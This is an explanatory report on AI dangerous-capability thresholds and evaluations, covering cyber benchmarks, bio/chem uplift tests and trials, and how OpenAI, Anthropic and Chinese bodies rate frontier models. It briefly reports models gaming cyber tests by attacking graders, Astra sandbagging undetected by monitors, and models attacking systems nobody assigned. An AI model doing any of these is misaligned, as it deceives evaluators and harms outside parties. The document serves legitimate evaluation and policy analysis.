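To study uplift in cyberattacks, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, a public benchmark. Software agents built on each model attempted the challenges in an isolated environment. They quickly solved many easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They rarely corrected a first attempt that went wrong. No human attackers took part, so the experiment measured the technical skills a model might provide to an attacker, not how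 much better an attacker would do with its help.

To test autonomy, they added 17 complex scenarios to a benchmark called PACEbench, for a total of 32 environments. They also proposed a defensive method in which one set of models attacks a system and another repairs it, over several rounds. Unlike the 2025 edition, this one gives no zones in its overview table, so it is harder to see how close each area is to a red line. The weaknesses this edition reports are also out of date, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity less than seven months later.

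Concordia AI tracks newer models separately on its monitoring platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform initially tracked cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

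### What Chinese companies and the government have said

Chinese companies have been slow to publish thresholds. In late 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. These included companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers and listed a framework for each of the five American companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

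China's AI industry has joint safety commitments, but they are much less specific than thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that a newer version of the commitments asks signatories to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The paper describes this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The wording could cover weapons and cyberattacks, but it mentions neither and sets no capability level at which a company must act.

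Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference argued that American limits on computing power can make this worse by leaving laboratories less of it for testing. This argument is somewhat persuasive for expensive evaluations, but writing down a threshold takes hardly any computing power.

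If companies mostly follow the rules they are given, government guidance matters more. The main document is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third edition. TC260, a national standards committee, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared the first edition, from September 2024, to a toolbox that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

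The second edition, from 2025, warned about losing control of knowledge related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That range is wider than the one in the laboratory's framework and closer to the Beijing line. But the warning describes a kind of risk without specifying how much help from a model would be too much.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The framework's preface warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that this is changing the balance between attack and defence. An appendix sets out principles for grading AI risks, so the government is moving towards some kind of risk levels.

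Other official documents cover AI risks less consistently. A government white paper on arms control discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but did not mention it in the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Asia Society still found that regulators were concerned mainly with information security and keeping politically sensitive content out of AI products.

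### Z.ai and the models anyone can download

Z.ai went further than its Chinese competitors in 2026. In August it had a new model with strong cyber abilities, GLM-5.3. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that Z.ai presented the model as good for defenders.

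But Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and other users then got access through an online service. Z.ai published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and other preparations.

This is how the companion framework treats a model in the yellow zone, although Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3 was in. Staged release gives defenders a head start only while the weights stay private. OpenAI can keep restricting Astra's strongest functions for years, but Z.ai can no longer do this with GLM-5.3 because it published the weights.

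In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the companion framework, which adopts the red and yellow lines of the 2026 version. It is the closest thing to a set of thresholds from a Chinese company that builds frontier models. But it consists of recommendations for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to holding back any particular model.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Many of the usual safeguards in the yellow zone, such as identity checks and filters on requests, work only while the developer controls access. Evaluators therefore have to ask what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by training it further. They should simulate such tampering before release rather than rely on the model's normal behaviour.

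For open-weight models, this means the Chinese method again matches the capability reading of the Beijing text, because a refusal that an attacker can remove does not justify placing a model in a safer zone.

### Can a model come back from the red zone?

A "red line" that suspends work only until the risk is acceptable is a conditional rule. The 2025 wording, under which a developer suspends "development and/or deployment", also lets a company stop deploying a model while it continues to build it. OpenAI's clause for Critical capability is stricter because it halts further development. Neither rule requires an outsider to agree before work resumes.

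The suspension of an open-weight release looks firmer, because safeguards that depend on controlled access cannot end it. The developer might instead remove the dangerous ability before the re-evaluation, which would also satisfy the Beijing line. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove once a model has been trained. Researchers have reversed attempts to do so by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even a well-filtered model may be able to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

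The companion framework adds societal resilience as a fourth dimension, which includes better cybersecurity and mandatory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A threshold is crossed only when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb, so an unchanged model that was unacceptable one year could be acceptable the next if society became better protected. Relying on resilience is more reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair flaws quickly, than for biological weapons. An open release would also expose every country at once, including those with the weakest protection.

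The most doubtful route is a change in what other models can do. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure a release's "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond existing tools and proprietary models. They propose the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. For example, novices might succeed at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts without AI, 40 per cent with the best closed model and 38 per cent with a new open one. The open model roughly matches the best closed model, so it needs standard evaluation. If the best closed model a year later raises novices' success rate to 70 per cent, the open model is now well below it and qualifies for lighter measures. Yet the open model still makes novices almost four times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI, and the closed model may refuse to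 help them.

Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and ask developers to review the threshold from time to time. They also require worst-case testing, which would reveal the 38 per cent. But if examiners compare that figure mainly with what closed models can do, dangerous open models will look less and less important as frontier models improve. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would avoid this.

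## How well can tests show that a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons?

Existing tests can show that a model answers hard questions about laboratory work better than most experts do, but not yet how many more people could make a weapon with its help. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models did about as well as novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out that the models had doubled novices' chances of success. Developers therefore rate their models mostly on indirect evidence, and some ratings reflect the developers' uncertainty rather than a finding.

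### From a feared attack to a test score

Examiners cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they start with the attack they fear and work out what to test. In assessing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI starts with the threat model for its High threshold, a novice who creates a known biological threat. It then looks for what stops most novices today, and hypothesizes that they lack wet-lab skills, meaning hands-on work with living material and chemicals. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down.

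Next, the company needs a proxy, a harmless task that requires the same skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. Experts attempt the task too, and their scores help the company choose an indicative threshold. Finally, staff weigh the scores with other evidence and decide on a rating.

A mistake at any step can make the final number misleading. A model that explains failed experiments would help novices a great deal if they fail mainly because they do not understand what went wrong. But if they fail because they cannot obtain materials or keep their samples clean, even a perfect score on a test of that skill would be little evidence that the model helps them.

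Developers often use sets of questions that a computer can mark as a proxy for a model's ability to help people make these weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They are easy to repeat and to compare across models. They fit Google DeepMind's threshold least well, because it depends on additional expected harm, and a benchmark score doesn't measure the probability of an attack or the number of victims.

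### Four tests of laboratory skill

OpenAI used four sets of questions to judge whether Astra had reached High.

| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, on errors in published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
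| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on procedures not available online | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one, which helps explain why the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI set its threshold close to the score a virologist would need to beat four out of five colleagues, and it used the same standard for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

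The last column matters because a refusal looks like a wrong answer, which can hide what a model knows. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound on the model's knowledge. On the tacit knowledge test, this adds 26.7 percentage points, equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions, and lifts Astra over the threshold, so that it passes three of the four thresholds instead of two.

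In its own testing, SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the score. If Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, its score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. That is still above the threshold, so the choice of method would not have changed the result here. But this method relies on the refused questions being no harder than the others, and they may well be the most dangerous and specialised ones.

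A bigger problem is saturation, which occurs when better models no longer score noticeably higher on a test. OpenAI believes the tacit knowledge test may already be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be getting there, and it is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave one test on which Astra scores above the threshold and one on which it scores below.

Of the two troubleshooting tests in this dispute, ProtocolQA contains egregious errors in common published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench contains subtler errors in procedures that experts wrote down from their own work. ProtocolQA should therefore be easier, and the human scores suggest that it is, yet Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench. Differences in wording and marking may explain this result, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a ten-point gap on either test.

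The thresholds also don't match the definition of High, which is about helping novices, because they compare models with experts at answering questions. A model could greatly help someone who knows almost nothing without knowing as much as a virologist, and even a model that knows more could be of little use to a beginner who cannot describe what went wrong. Anthropic uses the same virology test but considers a score notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 per cent, so a model that scored 25 per cent would have stood out at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Both companies' newest models score far above both levels.

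### Tests of new biological designs

For its Critical threshold, OpenAI assumes that the bottlenecks include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. It tests pathogen design with four prediction tasks. Three of them are new and use unpublished laboratory data so that a model cannot answer from memory.

| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-5.6 Sol |
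|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How coronaviruses interact with animal cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its surroundings evolve | 9.40, lower is better | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the tasks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI set the thresholds for the last three tasks using a survey of 14 outside experts and internal discussions. It writes that setting them was difficult and that it expects to change them.

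Astra scored so far below the thresholds for the second and third tasks that moderately lower thresholds would not change the result. On the virus shell task, Astra would have passed if the threshold had been 0.50. OpenAI based its threshold of 0.60 on expert guidance rather than on any known link to weapons. Anthropic runs a related task with data from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics, but requires the model only to beat a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available program that predicts properties of proteins. Claude Mythos 5.1 did so. Astra also easily beat ESM-2 on OpenAI's version, where ESM-2 scored 0.288. The two companies give their models different data and use different measures, so the scores are not comparable. But Anthropic reports a pass and OpenAI a failure on similar work, in large part because they set different thresholds.

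All four tasks are harmless proxies. The human protein is not a threat, the virus shells belong to a type of virus used in gene therapy, and the coronavirus experiment used test viruses that could not reproduce. OpenAI argues that the protein task is easier than open-ended design, so a model that fails it probably lacks the harder skill. This is a sensible use of a proxy, and a failure is more informative than a pass. The inference is weaker if a team could succeed without accurate predictions, for example by doing many more experiments.

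A model can also score low because it misinterprets the task. In one of the tests that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but it was not told that there was only one. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. If the test rewards a model for naming exactly the right protein, picking one at random would have earned about 20 per cent. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it interpreted the task more than its knowledge of proteins. Some earlier versions of the model had an advantage because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true", which revealed how many correct answers there were.

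SecureBio's outside testing of Astra also gave mixed results. The model scored 57.8 per cent on the virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but was slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9 against 66.5 per cent). It improved more on longer tasks it carried out by itself. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor. This kind of progress might matter more for new weapons than a few more points on a question set, but OpenAI has no indicative threshold for it.

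### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

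The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

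The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, with the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak and does not prove that the models were harmless.

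The other results suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. However, with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could be due to chance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

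Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis. The upper end of the interval may be the most useful number for a regulator, because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices five or ten times as successful at such tasks.

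This trial also has an unusually clear baseline. The control group could use the internet of 2025 but not generative AI. Google DeepMind's threshold requires this comparison, which is also close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools.

It is unclear how far the result applies to a real attack. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain them. Participants could practise only during the sessions, and four hours of training in using AI may have been too little. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But heavier users did no better in the cell task, so more use alone would probably not have changed much. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world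 effects.

### Why the question sets and the trial disagree

METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) points out that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By that standard, o3 had already passed OpenAI's indicative threshold for virology. Yet trial participants who could use o3 without filters blocking biological questions did not finish the core tasks significantly more often than the control group. So a model can pass this threshold without giving novices a large advantage in the laboratory.

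Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants' records support this. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents for another task, and the novices passed the mistakes on. The second explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

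When the task stays on a computer, the effect of AI looks much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who used AI models with novices who used only the internet on several sets of biological questions. The AI group did significantly better and also outperformed experts. Anthropic's own trial with Claude Mythos Preview also suggests a large effect. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, average scores for virology procedures ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

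These results are consistent if AI has made it much easier to know what to do but has helped less with doing it. A plan with 4.3 critical failures would presumably still fail, but the number is falling. Because a plan becomes far more useful when the last few failures disappear, steady improvement in written plans could lead to a sudden improvement in laboratory results.

Active Site's trial is hard to use for release decisions because its results, which appeared in February 2026, concern models that are now more than a year old. GovAI's essay recommends running such a trial every six months, separately from the companies' release schedules, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. It also calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, which would be harder to design. The commentary *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI helps experts before it helps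 novices, and that help for experts matters more for the worst outcomes. This is plausible for new weapons, because a novice would need far more help than an expert team, but no comparable laboratory trial has tested it.

### How Anthropic judged its newest models

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes its threshold for known weapons, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as though the model had passed that threshold. The model's scores on two long virology tasks, 0.81 and 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.80, supported this. A third test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the checks at companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score would mean the designs work.

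Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. It based this on people who had worked with the model, as the model's scores on computer tasks would not have supported that conclusion by themselves. In one task, the model had to predict how RNA sequences would behave and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them.

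Experts rated the help they got from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2 (specific information that saves an expert meaningful time). No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. They complained that the model's answers rarely contained new ideas, presented guesses as firm figures and played down obstacles until someone challenged the model. These complaints support Anthropic's conclusion, because its threshold is about replacing a world-leading specialist.

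In a separate exercise, biologists and AI specialists worked in teams for 16 hours on a defensive problem, protecting a crop against an invented disease. Teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than teams of general biologists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic did not compare teams with and without AI, so the participants' opinion is the only evidence from this exercise of how much the model added.

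The outside commentary *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but found the evidence limited. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part. The reviewers estimated that the human contestants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so more computing power might have raised its score. They were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, whereas OpenAI let SecureBio test Astra.

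Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two more 16-hour exercises, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, the model cut the time from 120 hours to 16, or by about 87 per cent. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's rating of the model but asked what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic's policy doesn't say, so its rating is harder to check than OpenAI's, however debatable OpenAI's thresholds are.

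### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for both fields, so none of the eight tests behind Astra's rating measures chemical weapons skills directly. Anthropic asks chemists, but it cites only three for Mythos 5.1. Two compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. An average would hide this disagreement, and no one can tell from the scores whether the third chemist asked harder questions or was worse at using the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's chemical tests from 2025 are too old to make up for the missing evidence.

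There are almost no public tests of whether AI models help people make nuclear weapons. OpenAI's capability assessment of Astra covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 under its Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons and autonomy. A good public test of a model's ability to help design nuclear weapons would itself be a security risk.

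### What a precautionary rating means

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and says it might change its mind after further laboratory trials. Anthropic has done much the same since it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. A company can give a model such a rating because it lacks proof of safety, even if nobody has measured a dangerous amount of help.

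This is a reasonable policy when a mistake could kill thousands of people and the safeguards are affordable. But people who cite these ratings as evidence that chatbots can already guide amateurs to a weapon are claiming more than the companies have. The ratings can also give companies less reason to keep measuring what their models can do. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has passed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. A model that barely raises doubts and one that would help thousands of novices can then have the same rating for years.

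Reports of misuse also do not show how much a model helps. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had described several cases in which scientific researchers used its models for this purpose. These cases are alarming because they show that people with relevant training have tried, but measuring the uplift would require knowing how far the same researchers would have got without the model.

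### Has any model crossed the Beijing weapons line?

The public evidence does not show that a model has crossed the red line by helping novices. The best estimate from the laboratory trial is a modest benefit that may be zero, and the trial tested making something rather than designing it. A generous reading of the treaty clause would extend the red line to production, but even that reading requires substantial help. A model from late 2026 might give that much help, but no published laboratory trial shows this.

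The case is considerably stronger for expert teams. In discussing chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable. "Significantly" here seems to mean much the same as "substantially" in the Beijing line, which covers help to any actor.

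Anthropic's threshold for new weapons once used similar words. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors until a May 2026 revision limited it to AI that can replace scarce experts. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. The same model can therefore be below Anthropic's threshold and over the scientists' line. The new wording is more precise, but the change also moved the threshold away from something Anthropic believes its models may already do.

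Anthropic's evidence on design is mixed. Scientists on the company's staff tried to plan a new or enhanced agent with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that the model "contributed substantially to the design work". The plans were only marginally feasible, mostly because of gaps in the laboratory and operational steps. Those gaps matter a lot for Anthropic's threshold, which covers the process from design to deployment, but hardly matter for a red line that covers only design. However, the exercise had no control group, so it can't show whether the scientists made better plans with the model than they would have made alone. Anthropic also gives the model's weak open-ended design ability as one reason for placing it below the threshold for new weapons, and OpenAI's design tests suggest that Astra has clear limits too.

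Under the capability reading of the red line, at least one current model has probably crossed it for biological or chemical weapons. This conclusion relies on Anthropic's judgement about its own model rather than a measured increase in anyone's ability, and a developer could dispute it by arguing that 2 out of 4 is not "substantial". Under the product reading, the answer depends on whether filters and access checks stop hostile teams from getting the same help. None of these capability tests measures that. The public evidence does not support an answer for nuclear weapons under either reading.

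## How well can tests and incidents show that a model can carry out cyberattacks by itself?

Tests can show that a model can break into a particular system by itself, and for the best current models that evidence is strong. Tests show much less about how well a model would do against an organisation that is watching for intruders, and almost nothing about how much money its victims would lose. Real incidents provide only some of the missing evidence. In some, models attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack, but the published accounts describe no serious financial loss. In the best-known campaign, people still made the main decisions.

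### Why break-ins are easier to test than weapons

Examiners can hide a secret text on a protected computer and ask the model to retrieve it. If the model returns the right text, it got in. A program can check the text in a second, so nobody has to judge whether the answer would have been useful to a novice.

Cyber tests can also use real targets. A biologist who tests help with weapons must use harmless proxies, whereas a security tester can set up an isolated machine and let the model attack the same browser that millions of people use. Cyber tests are also easier to repeat. The largest laboratory trial in biology needed eight weeks and 153 volunteers, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could run one cyber exercise 122 times.

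Automatic marking still makes mistakes. OpenAI used an AI agent to check answers on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browsers, because it found that the public marking program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw. In ExploitGym, another test, a model must retrieve the secret text and also pass an automated check that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Shortcuts are common, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the secret text by attacking the marking system has shown some hacking skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure.

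A clean success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is harder to interpret because it proves only that the model didn't do the task under those conditions. The model may lack the ability, or the examiners may have stopped it too early. AISI found that larger computing budgets raise measured ability. A model may also fail on purpose, and in OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

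Defences also change. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to establish because people keep finding new flaws and repairing old ones. A test built on last year's software may therefore measure a model's ability to carry out attacks that no longer work on any important system.

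### The tests behind Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI based Astra's rating on automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts and outside testing by the security company Irregular. It had already retired two older tests for its High level because models were scoring near the maximum on them.

The best-known result comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model also receives the repair for each flaw. A program records up to 16 signs of progress, the last of which is that the model can run commands of its choice in the attacked program. Astra scored 100 per cent, even on its lowest reasoning setting.

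That score is less impressive than it looks because the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. A model that succeeded in only half of its attempts would still average about 97 per cent (1 − 0.5⁵), even without credit for partial progress. OpenAI also thinks the model may have seen some of the material in training (contamination), which would inflate the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

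To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These two flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because descriptions of them could not have been in Astra's training data.

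Sandbox Bench has a similar advantage. It contains 22 targets resembling software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets: four of the five programs that run code, five of the 14 that read files and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. Sol broke one target. OpenAI says further layers of protection surround this software, so breaking a target means getting through only one layer of defence.

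| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer V8 flaws | Exploit 20 recently published flaws | Much higher success rate than Sol | – |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 isolated targets | 10 | 1 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 99.2%, best of four attempts | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
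| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete ten long attack scenarios | 59% of attempts | 27% of attempts |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 52% | 51% |

The supervised trials come closest to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Astra received a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools. OpenAI's experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

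In the browser trial, Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra started from an ordinary user account, which a real attacker would first need to obtain. It found several previously unknown flaws and took full control of a machine within 12 hours.

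The length of a trial is a poor guide to its cost. Astra could use up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task, so the 41 hours of the browser trial could represent as much as 2,624 hours of agent work (64 × 41). A criminal would have to pay for that work but would not need a team of experts who had spent years studying browsers.

It is slightly unclear whether the model met the definition's condition of working "without human intervention". The experts gave no technical advice, but they discovered that the first target was too easy and sent the model back to work with a new goal, which was an intervention in some sense. This probably shouldn't change the rating, since an attacker could just as easily have named the official release as the target from the start.

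### How hardened is "hardened", and how many are "many"?

Irregular's results are less dramatic than those of OpenAI's trials. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber as a set of real, current products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Sol. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser and a mobile device. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest group.

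Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra cannot solve such targets. If it had a one in five chance of solving each challenge, independently of the others, it would fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). Irregular's difficulty ratings are also rough, because they are based on predictions. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, so some of the Hard challenges must have been easier for it than their rating suggests.

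The browser results show how much depends on the set-up. Irregular ran the browser without its content sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and noted that the flaw Astra used would not be enough to take over a browser with ordinary settings. In OpenAI's trial, Astra did get past the sandbox. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI gave the model web access and large teams of subagents for a day and a half, whereas Irregular's tests ran without public internet access.

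"Hardened" could mean at least three things: a product with some of its protections missing, the official release with its normal protections, or a system that a skilled security team has locked down further and monitors. Astra beat the first two in OpenAI's browser trial. It also beat an operating system in what OpenAI calls a hardened configuration, though it attacked from a user account inside that system. The best outside evidence on the third kind is Irregular's negative result.

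The word "many" raises a similar problem. The two products in the supervised trials are not many in the everyday sense, but billions of people use browsers and operating systems, so one flaw can expose a very large number of machines. The public total may be two if only complete attacks on hardened critical systems count, but Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber add considerably to it if each zero-day in a real product counts.

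OpenAI's rating is reasonable as a cautious judgement. A model that can do this to two of the most closely examined kinds of software can probably do it to others, and it would be foolish to wait for many more examples before adding safeguards. But an outsider with the same test results could have rated Astra High without misreading the definition. OpenAI published indicative thresholds for its biology tests, but no comparable ones for its cyber tests. The results clearly show that Astra is much better than Sol, but rating Astra Critical also required a judgement about what two undefined words mean.

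### From a single flaw to a whole network

Besides finding a flaw, an intruder has to move from one computer to the next, find something valuable and evade defenders. AISI tests some of these steps on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

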